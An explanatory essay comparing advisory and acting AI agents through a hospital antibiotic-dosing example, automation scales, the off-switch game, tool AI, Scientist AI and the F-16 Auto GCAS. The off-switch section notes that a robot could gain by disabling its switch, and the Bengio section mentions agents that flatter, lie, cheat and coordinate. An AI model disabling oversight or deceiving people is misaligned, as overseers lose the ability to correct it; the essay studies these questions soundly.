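# Advisory and acting AI agents: human decisions, transparency and the supervision of agent teams

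## Agents, operators and the steps between advice and action

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually with software tools. It can search a database, run code, fill in a form or send an order. Most current agents are built around a large language model. Advisory agents only investigate and recommend. Acting agents can also change things outside the conversation, such as a bank balance, a file or a prescription, with or without someone's prior approval. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the agent at work and answers for the result. In the 1970s, engineers working on undersea vehicles were already studying how much a machine should do before its operator decides. Engineers later studied the same question for aircraft and air traffic control.

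Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the literature and found no standard definition of an agent, noting that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A system that investigates for an hour and then gives a recommendation fits Anthropic's definition, but it fits OpenAI's only if advice counts as accomplishing the task. This confusion also affects users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it might go.

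### One agent in five versions

Take an invented example. A hospital runs an agent that reads laboratory results and medication charts. One patient is taking an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood, and this morning's test shows the kidneys working less well, so the usual dose will start to build up. The operator is a pharmacist with authority to adjust doses. The hospital could run the agent in any of these versions:

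- (a) It flags the abnormal result and does nothing more.
- (b) It recommends a lower dose and gives its reasons. The pharmacist writes the order, or doesn't.
- (c) It prepares the order and waits for the pharmacist to accept, change or refuse it.
- (d) It announces the new dose and changes the order after thirty minutes unless the pharmacist stops it.
- (e) It changes the order and reports the change.

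All five versions could use the same model reading the same chart. Versions (a) and (b) are advisory and the rest are acting, although (c) changes nothing without approval. The stop in (c) is an approval gate, and the thirty minutes in (d) are a veto window.

Each step from one version to the next changes something different. Going from (b) to (c) moves only the clerical work to the agent, and the pharmacist still decides. Going from (c) to (d) changes what happens when the pharmacist doesn't respond. If an emergency calls the pharmacist away, the old dose stands under (c), but the new one takes effect under (d). Neither default is safe in itself, because if the agent is right, an unanswered request under (c) leaves the patient on too much of the drug. Under (e), the pharmacist can correct a change only after it has been made.

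How useful a correction is depends on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the need for a person's approval, which depends on how the designers set up the agent, from reversibility, which is a property of the action itself. The pharmacist can cancel an order only until a nurse gives the dose, whichever version the hospital runs.

### Three scales of automation

The best-known way of grading such versions comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives the motive: people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and the levels were there to counter that idea. The wording has varied over the years. The US Federal Aviation Administration printed ten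 levels in its design guidance, FAA's *Automation* (2003), which run as follows from low to high:

1. The system offers no assistance.
2. It offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the selection to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out an action if the user approves.
6. It allows the user a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then informs the user.
8. It acts and informs the user only on request.
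9. It acts and informs the user only if the system finds that necessary.
10. It acts without human intervention.

Hospital versions (b), (c), (d) and (e) correspond to levels 4, 5, 6 and 7. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, cut the list to nine levels by trimming the top, which leaves those four numbers unchanged. He was writing for air traffic controllers and pilots, who had argued for years about whether operators should stay "in the loop", and he answered that this is "not a binary choice". But for tasks with more uncertainty and risk, the FAA's guidance is that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, which is version (b) in the hospital.

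Version (a) does not fit this list well. Every level above the first concerns choosing an action or carrying it out. A flag does neither, so (a) falls under "no assistance", even though it could help a pharmacist who would otherwise have missed the result.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. Version (a) automates the first two heavily and leaves the other two to the pharmacist. Version (b) also partly automates the third, since the agent proposes a decision that the pharmacist can reject. Version (c) adds the fourth. Versions (d) and (e) cover all four, leaving the pharmacist to interrupt or correct. "How automated is it?" is therefore a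 poor question to ask about a product, because an agent can read charts fully automatically and have no power over orders.

Both of these scales came before language-model agents, which may work for hours on a task with many decisions in it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore grade the user's role over the whole task. Their running example is a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, which they give to the same agent at five levels:

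- As an *operator*, the user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on demand.
- As a *collaborator*, the user shares planning and execution with the agent and can take over at any point.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The user can ask for changes but may have no way to take control directly.
- As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a consequential action that needs a signature.
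- As an *observer*, the user can read the activity logs and has an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

Their "operator" is narrower than the ordinary word, because it means only a user who steers every stage. In the ordinary sense, the pharmacist is the operator in all five hospital versions, including the one where the agent has already changed the dose. Their "user" is broader than the ordinary word, since it can be another AI agent.

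Versions (a) and (b) belong at the operator level, because the pharmacist runs the patient's treatment and the agent only contributes to it. Version (c) is harder to place, because approval before action appears at both the first level (operator) and the fourth (approver). Here the pharmacist is an approver, because the agent has watched the chart, chosen the dose and drafted the order without being asked, and needs only a signature. If the pharmacist had decided on a change and asked for a draft, the same approval step would belong to the operator level. Version (d) doesn't fit any level exactly, because an approver's agent waits for approval and an observer can stop only the whole agent, not a single order. Version (e) roughly matches the observer level, with a report instead of a log. The two middle roles don't appear in the example because it involves a single decision, but they would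 if the agent and the pharmacist reviewed all of a patient's medicines together.

| Version | Level (of ten) | Work the agent does | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) flags the result | 1, for want of a better place | acquires and analyses information | operator |
| (b) recommends a dose | 4 | also proposes a decision | operator |
| (c) prepares the order for approval | 5 | also carries out the decision once the pharmacist approves | approver |
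| (d) changes the order unless stopped | 6 | all four stages, subject to a veto | between approver and observer |
| (e) changes the order and reports | 7 | all four stages | observer |

Newer schemes tend to have fewer levels. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatching with three settings: suggestion, approval and automatic. The mine can choose the setting separately for each agent and each class of situation, but the automatic setting covers only reversible actions that people have authorised in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has much the same three levels, plus an observing level below them and a level above them at which an agent may delegate bounded authority to other agents. Neither scheme includes the veto window. This is a little odd, because Sheridan and Verplank's scale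 has had one for decades and it is an obvious compromise when an agent works faster than people can approve its actions.

### Terms that people often confuse

Capability is what an agent can do, and autonomy is how far its designers let it work without the operator. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent has little of it if it must consult the user before each action, and a modestly capable one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction in an experiment where 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with help from one language model in three roles. As an Advisor, it proposed an offer and the player decided. As a Coach, it commented on the player's own offer before the player sent it. As a Delegate, it made the offer on the player's behalf. Since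 the model was the same, any difference in results between the roles would come from the arrangement.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job but still needs approval. They rate each agent on what it can do and on what the company allows it to do, and the first rating caps the second. They point out that when an agent only advises, its errors do harm indirectly, by making human decisions worse, but once it acts, its errors are themselves actions. They expect most real applications to stay at the lowest three of the five permitted levels, the highest of which is supervised action.

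In practice, it is hard to measure autonomy without also measuring capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no human help, then adding help until it passes, and grading it by the least human involvement it needed. But an agent can fail without help either because the task is beyond it or because its designers made it wait for permission, and only a record of what the helper did would show which. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) notes that the person working with an AI system is often not the one who chose its level of autonomy, and may not be the one who bears institutional responsibility for the consequences. For example, a hospital committee, or the vendor through its default settings, probably chose between (c) and (d), rather than the pharmacist.

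Transparency, explanation and interpretability are also easy to confuse. Transparency is how far the operator can see what the agent is doing, why, and what it expects to happen (one widely used model makes these its three levels). Much of it comes from the trace, the record an agent shows of its plan, reasoning, tool calls and results. For the antibiotic, the trace might show the kidney test, the dosing table the agent looked up and the drug level it predicts for tomorrow. An explanation is a statement of reasons, such as "kidney function has fallen, so the dose should too". It is faithful only if it states what actually produced the recommendation. If the agent chose the lower dose because that dose is common on the ward, the explanation about the kidneys is unfaithful, even though the pharmacology is correct. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to find out what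 drives its outputs. It might one day show whether an explanation is faithful, but it is laboratory work that pharmacists don't do as part of patient care.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how often the operator accepts the agent's advice or work. Adoption comes earlier, when a person or an organisation decides to use the agent at all. The three do not always match. Sheridan describes operators who do not quite trust their automation yet sometimes expect it to know more than it does. His example is Asiana Flight 214, which struck the seawall at San Francisco airport in 2013. The automatic throttle had switched to a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and neither the two pilots nor the observer noticed. Investigators blamed "expectancy, workload, fatigue and automation reliance". A trust questionnaire would have been a poor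 predictor of what the crew did in the last minute. Zhu and colleagues likewise distinguished which form of help people preferred, how often they used it, and what they gained. A player could like the Advisor and call on it, but then rewrite its offer.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The FAA guidance divides its effects into errors of commission, where people follow the automation despite conflicting evidence, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it. Version (a) of the hospital agent has no power over any order, but it can still affect patients by causing errors of omission. A pharmacist who has come to depend on its flags may stop reading the results that carry none.

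### Where the views divide

One view is that agents should advise and leave consequential decisions to people, which in the hospital means stopping at (b). Another is that agents should act within set limits, as in (d) or (e), while people supervise the work as a whole and step in where needed. A third view is that the choice of version settles less than it appears to, because a human sign-off protects only under certain conditions, and much depends on tests of whether an approval is a real decision. A pharmacist who clears two hundred orders an hour has version (c) on paper and something close to (e) in practice. Much of this disagreement is about facts: whether people with advice do better than agents acting alone, whether seeing an agent's reasons helps operators catch its mistakes, whether a language-model agent's account of its own work is reliable enough to check it by, whether opaque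 behaviour puts people off using agents in high-stakes work, and how much one person can check in a day. How much one person can check is harder to answer when the operator faces a team of agents under an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides a task among the others and combines their work, because someone then has to decide at which points in the team's work a person can say no.

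## The case for agents that advise and leave the decision to people

People who want agents to stop at advice have different reasons for it, and some of them would accept a looser limit than that. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, described the choice in a March 2025 essay for Project Syndicate. The Gulf Times printed the essay, and MIT's *Two Models for Agentic AI* (2025) summarises it. Developers can build "AI as adviser", which gives a person tailored recommendations, or "autonomous AI", which takes decisions on the person's behalf. Acemoglu wants the adviser, though he doesn't think the models are weak. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he praised their coding and mathematical proofs.

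Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, make a narrower argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They oppose systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and prefer "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. Their premises support advisory agents, but their conclusion doesn't require agents to be advisory. Even version (e) of the hospital agent, which changes the dose and then reports it, isn't fully autonomous in their sense if it can only change doses.

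Two other proposals come from worries about far more powerful systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

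### Five premises and the objections to them

The most obvious argument for advisory agents is that a person can stop an error before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues point out that language models produce false statements that look correct, and that an agent working through several steps can build one error on another. They cite a false alarm around 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had already rushed to their stations when people compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. The main objection is that people often fail to catch bad advice, which experiments on advised people can test. People could catch the missile error because they had other warning systems to check against, but a pharmacist who sees only the agent's summary has no second source. Mitchell and colleagues also note that steps which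 look safe individually can combine into something harmful, so a person who approves each step separately may never see the harm.

Another premise is that the person knows things the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, observe that even a machine that perfectly understands what someone wants may lack "some key datum" and choose a course that the person knows to be disastrous. Suppose the pharmacist has just heard that the patient starts dialysis this afternoon, which changes how fast the antibiotic leaves the blood. The dialysis isn't in the chart yet, so the agent's lower dose may be wrong. This premise is also empirical and can stop being true. Once the hospital connects the agent to the dialysis schedule, the pharmacist loses that advantage and may know less about the patient than the agent does. Some information, such as what a patient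 said at the bedside, may never be recorded, but how often it changes the right dose will vary by ward.

The third premise, that someone answerable should have made the decision, is mostly a moral one. A patient harmed by a wrong dose can ask a pharmacist for reasons, and a professional body can hold the pharmacist to account. The main objection starts from an empirical question, whether the pharmacist really made the decision. If the hospital chose the system and set the pace of work, a pharmacist who signs off on a dose may take the blame despite having had little control.

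Acemoglu puts more weight on how making decisions benefits people. His essay argues that people learn and keep a sense of purpose by making decisions and thinking about the outcomes, and he fears that discovery will become rare if they delegate every decision. The case for advisory agents therefore assumes that people who receive advice keep the skill to decide. The essay offers no data for this empirical claim, and advice may also weaken skill. A pharmacist who reads the recommended dose first gets little practice at working it out. A hospital that cared most about skill might do better with an agent like the Coach in the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which commented on the player's own offer.

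Finally, operators may accept a system more readily if they can overrule it. Mitchell and colleagues ask that people keep the ability to say "no" when a system departs from human goals, but their concern is control. Whether this ability also makes people more willing to use agents is an empirical question. The main objection is that acceptance can undercut the first premise. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right, so they may check a popular adviser less than an unpopular one.

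Acemoglu has two arguments that don't depend on errors. He expects autonomous agents to replace more workers than advisory agents would, and MIT reproduces a later remark of his that selling agents as substitutes for people is "a losing proposition". The other argument, which he calls the most important, is about bargaining. When a company buys a part from a supplier, both gain from the trade, but they have to settle the price. A buyer known never to compromise can force a very low price on a supplier with nowhere else to sell. Few people have the nerve or the wish to behave like this, but a developer could train an agent to do it every time. If both sides have such agents, the result resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly cannot swerve has an advantage, but two such drivers will crash. An advisory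 agent might recommend the same hard line, but a person would still have to decide to follow it.

This is a good argument against one kind of acting agent, but a weaker one against acting agents in general, because a company could also program its agent to accept any price within a fair range, and a determined executive can stick to an adviser's hard line throughout a negotiation. The argument also doesn't apply to the hospital, where the agent isn't bargaining with anyone.

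### What it is worth to defer to a person

The value of the first two premises depends on how well the person can tell good proposals from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small model of this, the off-switch game, which they built to find out when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. U can be positive or negative, and the robot has only probabilities for it. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

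- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Waiting is an approval gate, so strictly speaking the game describes version (c) of the hospital agent. Version (b) has the same value, except that the pharmacist also has to write the order.

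Write E for the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) for the probability that the person allows an action worth U. Without the person, the robot does best to act if E[U] is above zero and to do nothing otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore:

gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

A perfect reviewer allows every good action and stops every bad one, which simplifies this to:

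gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

With a perfect reviewer, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot learns from the person's answer whether U is positive, and free information that a decision-maker can use never leaves them worse off on average.

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 30 with probability 0.2. Acting without review has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Deferring to a perfect reviewer, who approves every good action and blocks every bad one, raises the expected value to 8, a gain of 6 over acting without review. A reviewer who approves every good action but catches only half the bad ones lets through a loss of 30 one time in ten, so the expected value is 8 − 3 = 5 and the gain is 3.

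Real reviewers also refuse some good actions, and reviewing takes time. Suppose the reviewer catches a share c of the bad actions and wrongly refuses a share r of the good ones, and the time for each review is worth k. Deferring is then worth 2 + 6c − 8r − k, so it is better than acting only if 6c is larger than 8r + k.

| Reviewer | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, at no cost | 8 | 6 |
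| Catches half the bad actions, approves all good ones | 5 | 3 |
| Catches half the bad actions, refuses one good action in ten | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| The same, with a review cost of 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Approves everything, with a review cost of 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Tosses a coin, at no cost | 1 | −1 |

If the agent in the example improves until its action is good 98 times in 100, acting at once is worth 9.2. A perfect reviewer raises that to only 9.8, so a review that costs 1 is not worthwhile. If the odds instead stay as they were and the loss rises from 30 to 100, acting at once is worth −12, so without a reviewer the agent should do nothing. A perfect reviewer makes the proposal worth 8, but a reviewer who misses half the bad actions makes it worth −2, which is worse than never proposing the action. Higher stakes therefore make a good reviewer more valuable, but they also make a mediocre one dangerous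 if the organisation treats approval as permission to attempt things it would otherwise leave alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew similar conclusions about imperfect people. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They then gave the robot a bell-curve belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and derived this result:

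gain = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The first term has to be larger than the second, which happens when the robot is very unsure and the person's approval closely follows what the action is worth.

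A designer can't get around this by making the agent doubt itself more. In their simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was more willing to wait but produced less value, and value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also admit that in their game the person is the only source of information about U. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide.

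Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original's bell curve and formula for mistakes are usually unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add imperfectly rational people and a cost for each message. They again find that an AI system must be uncertain about what the person wants to leave its off switch alone. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask at each of many steps. It asks because of rewards it has learned, so it doesn't need built-in doubt about the person's wishes.

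None of this is evidence that agents now in use weigh a person's judgement in this way, but a hospital can do the same calculation for each type of order. Estimating c and r is the hard part, because a record of approvals and refusals doesn't show which decisions were right.

### Why the person must see the grounds

The game also shows why the case for advice needs transparency. Suppose the pharmacist's screen shows only a new dose and buttons to accept or refuse it, and the pharmacist has no other information about the patient. The pharmacist's answer then can't depend on whether the dose is right, so the review is no more likely to stop a bad dose than a good one. Whatever the chance of approval, deferring is worth no more than the better of acting at once and doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person can usually see enough of what the robot is about to do to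 make "a somewhat informed choice".

People's private knowledge still helps when the reasons for an agent's advice are hidden, but it helps less. The pharmacist who knows about the patient's dialysis also has to know whether the agent took it into account. If it did, adjusting the dose again would introduce an error.

Supporters of advisory systems have therefore asked for more than a recommendation. In slides for a US presidential science council, Acemoglu (2023) called for "legible AI" that gives reliability scores with accurate sources and lets people question its reasoning and test how the answer changes with the inputs. Karnofsky wanted a tool to show the likely intermediate effects of the action it rated highest, and which other actions scored well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed short explanations that a person or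 another AI could probe argument by argument, much as scientists review each other's work. For the antibiotic, a pharmacist would want at least the kidney result, the dosing rule and the facts that would change the answer. This helps only if the system shows the reasons that actually produced the dose.

### When the adviser may have aims of its own

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky thought that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone deliberately, because nothing in its instructions would tell it to maximise anything in the world. It could still misunderstand a question. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by working out which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out the action,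 while a tool summarises the calculation for the user. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a tool by leaving out the instruction to carry out the action.

Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that advanced AI would come from software rewriting itself, which would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted both claims, and suggested that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that even a tool must act to gather data. He proposed fixing the data in advance, perhaps allowing a few safe ways of collecting more, and having the tool recommend any further collection for people to review. People could drop some of these reviews once experience showed that the steps worked, so even his proposal allows some autonomy. The third was that developers would build agents anyway in a race for power. Karnofsky answered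 that people so reckless would also ignore theories of safe design, and that security measures were the right response. His distinction between tools and agents is useful, but he also expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and by 2025 Bengio and colleagues were describing generalist agents as the leading companies' main focus.

Modern training raises a more basic problem for the tool idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can acquire goals in two ways. The models first learn to imitate text written by people who had goals. Developers then reward them for answers that human raters approve of, and so for their effect on the rater. A familiar result is flattery. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, written after a series of incidents with misbehaving agents in 2026,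 Bengio offers the same two causes as hypotheses to explain the misconduct. If he is right, a model that can only advise may still choose its words for their effect, and could steer even a pharmacist who personally approves every order.

LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into three parts: the means to act, goals, and intelligence. An ordinary advisory agent has limited means to act. Scientist AI is an attempt to limit goals as well, while keeping the intelligence. Its design has three stages:

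1. Before training, software labels most of the text as claims that someone made. "A journal reported that the drug is safe" goes in as a fact about the journal, and whether the drug is safe remains an open question.
2. A predictor learns to estimate the probability that statements are true, given those data. Its training never rewards it for what happens in the world after it answers. A second component proposes intermediate statements that could explain the answer, and the predictor assigns each a probability, so a person can inspect the chain.
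3. Ordinary code around the predictor decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the predicted increase in the risk of harm, compared with staying silent, exceeds a threshold.

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training accidentally producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, partly because a predictor would have to understate danger consistently across many questions to cause serious harm, but they do not measure either quantity. They also specify what the labelling software must achieve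 without giving a finished algorithm for it.

The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that others build on top of the predictor. It also measures harm by what a good reasoner would expect from the training data, so it can miss a hazard that is absent from the data. For the pharmacist, the everyday danger is an honest mistake. A Scientist AI would remove one reason to distrust the grounds shown on the screen, but someone would still have to notice that those grounds omitted the dialysis.

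The project has since won public funding but does not yet have a product. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Some of it will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, puts the first demonstrations of working products in 2027. The Scientist AI's first job will be to monitor other companies' agents, estimate the chance that an action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk exceeds a threshold that people choose. In that job, it won't advise a person about each action. LawZero is also researching agents built on the predictor (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

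## The case for agents that act within limits while people supervise

A monitor that blocks dangerous actions, like the one LawZero plans, makes sense only if agents act. Supporters of supervised action think many agents should. In the hospital, they would choose version (d) or (e) and let the agent change the doses of certain drugs within a set range while the pharmacist handles exceptions.

### What prior approval costs

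Some decisions come too fast for a person to approve, and others are too numerous. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that a person might follow one agent closely but not hundreds. Supervisors therefore have to decide where to focus their limited attention. Suppose a pharmacist has an hour to review 120 dose changes, of which 100 are routine. Reviewing them all leaves 30 seconds for each. If an agent makes the routine changes itself, the pharmacist has three minutes for each of the other 20. The benefit depends on sorting the changes correctly, since a dangerous one classed as routine would get no review.

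A reviewer can also reject good proposals. For the agent in the earlier example that is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer who stops every bad action but also refuses one good action in ten lowers the value from 9.2 to 8.8, even if nothing is subtracted for the review itself. Experiments, such as the bargaining games that Zhu and colleagues ran, are needed to measure how often real reviewers do this.

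An organisation can also prevent much harm without reading any proposals, by restricting what the agent can do. If the hospital's agent has no access to opioid orders, it can't raise an opioid dose, however bad its reasoning. This limit works as well on the two-hundredth order of the day as on the first, whereas a pharmacist checking orders becomes less reliable when tired.

### Gwern's reply to tool AI

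The pseudonymous essayist Gwern answered Karnofsky's proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay predicts that people will choose agents because systems that can act will be more useful than systems that only advise, but it doesn't claim that agents are safe.

Part of the argument is economic. As machines speed up the other steps of a process, the slowest step comes to determine the speed of the whole, which engineers call Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast, and competitors without that person will beat it. Gwern also mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost money faster than the staff could find the fault. Such firms can't keep many people in the loop and stay competitive, so they also have few people ready to step in when something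 goes wrong. The example therefore supports the prediction, but it weakens the case for relying on people to supervise.

Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program chose most of the moves, and people added a good deal by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine because the program has complete information about the board, so the person has no private knowledge like the pharmacist's news about the dialysis.

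The other part of the argument is that acting can make a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look at, which experiment to run and how long to think will usually learn more than one that works from whatever data it receives. For example, a medical trial that can stop early or shift patients between treatments can reach an answer with fewer patients than a fixed design. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

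This argument works better against Karnofsky's tool, which has fixed data, than against an advisory agent, which can already decide which records to search and which calculations to run. The advisory agent gives up only what it could learn by changing something, for instance by ordering another blood test. The economic argument is also weaker for a hospital pharmacy than for a trading firm. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and the pharmacy has much more of both and much less need to save milliseconds.

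### When a warning came too late

In a well-documented US Air Force case, automatic action succeeded where warnings had failed. According to Air Force Magazine, 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths came from flying a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. The programme manager, Amy Burns, told the magazine that engineers had given the F-16 six different warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and conscious pilots often found that they came too early and ignored them or switched them off. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that even a pilot who wants to respond may not recognise the warning correctly or may fly the escape manoeuvre badly.

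In 2014 the Air Force began fitting the F-16 with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain.
2. In flight, the computer locates the aircraft on the map and constantly recalculates the path it would follow if it began to recover now.
3. If that path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
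4. It then gives control back to the pilot.

The computer steps in when the pilot would have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. In tests, pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the system rarely interrupts deliberate maneuvers. It shows a cue and sounds a warning before it takes over, and the pilot can disable it. The design rules, in order of priority, were to do no harm, to avoid interfering and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots would have switched off a system that got in their way. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

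*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times, and around the third call Auto GCAS pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

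By then, according to Shapiro's Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the developers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the US Navy was about to install it on two of its jets. The count of rescues comes from the manufacturer, but it is more convincing than most such counts because the system acts only when a pilot has too little time to recover unaided.

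The Auto GCAS case shows that a person's approval can be worthless when it comes too late. It doesn't show that a language-model agent should be free to act, because Auto GCAS is the supervisor and the pilot does the open-ended work. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes collision-avoidance systems as supervisors and notes that they can supervise complex flight software instead of a pilot. Auto GCAS is therefore more like the limits around an agent than like the agent itself.

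Hobbs and colleagues set out what such a limit needs. There must be a precise condition that the system should never break, a model that predicts what happens next, and a backup action that keeps the system safe. They define the safe states as

S = {x : φ(t; x) is in A for all t ≥ 0}

Here A is the set of states that currently break no rule, and φ(t; x) is the state that the backup action would reach after time t, starting from x. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in A, since it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't in S, because braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the brakes can slow a car by at most one unit of speed per second, the highest safe speed at distance d from the wall is √(2d). At a distance of 8, the highest safe speed is 4, and the limit has to apply before the car exceeds it.

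Most office or hospital work lacks at least one of these conditions. No equation predicts how a patient will respond to a dose as reliably as physics predicts a dive, and there is no equivalent of pulling up, since stopping an antibiotic may be as dangerous as giving too much. Even in aviation, the backup is harder to choose once other aircraft are involved. Pulling up could cause a mid-air collision, so the engineers gave the companion system for avoiding other aircraft nine manoeuvres.

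### Doing nothing, asking or acting

A pilot about to hit the ground almost certainly wants the aircraft to pull up, but it is usually less clear what an agent's user wants. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Horvitz, gives a rule for such cases. Horvitz built a program called LookOut that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment.

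The rule is to choose whichever option has the highest expected value. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, and let doing nothing be worth 0. Suppose that acting gains 10 if the user wants it and loses 30 if not. Asking gains 7 if the user wants the action, because the question takes time, and loses 1 if not, because it is a nuisance. Then:

- acting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
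- asking is worth 7p − (1 − p) = 8p − 1

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.125. Acting is better than asking when 40p − 30 is greater than 8p − 1, so when p is above about 0.91. If the agent couldn't ask, it would act whenever p is above 0.75, so the option of asking makes it more cautious about acting and more willing to offer help.

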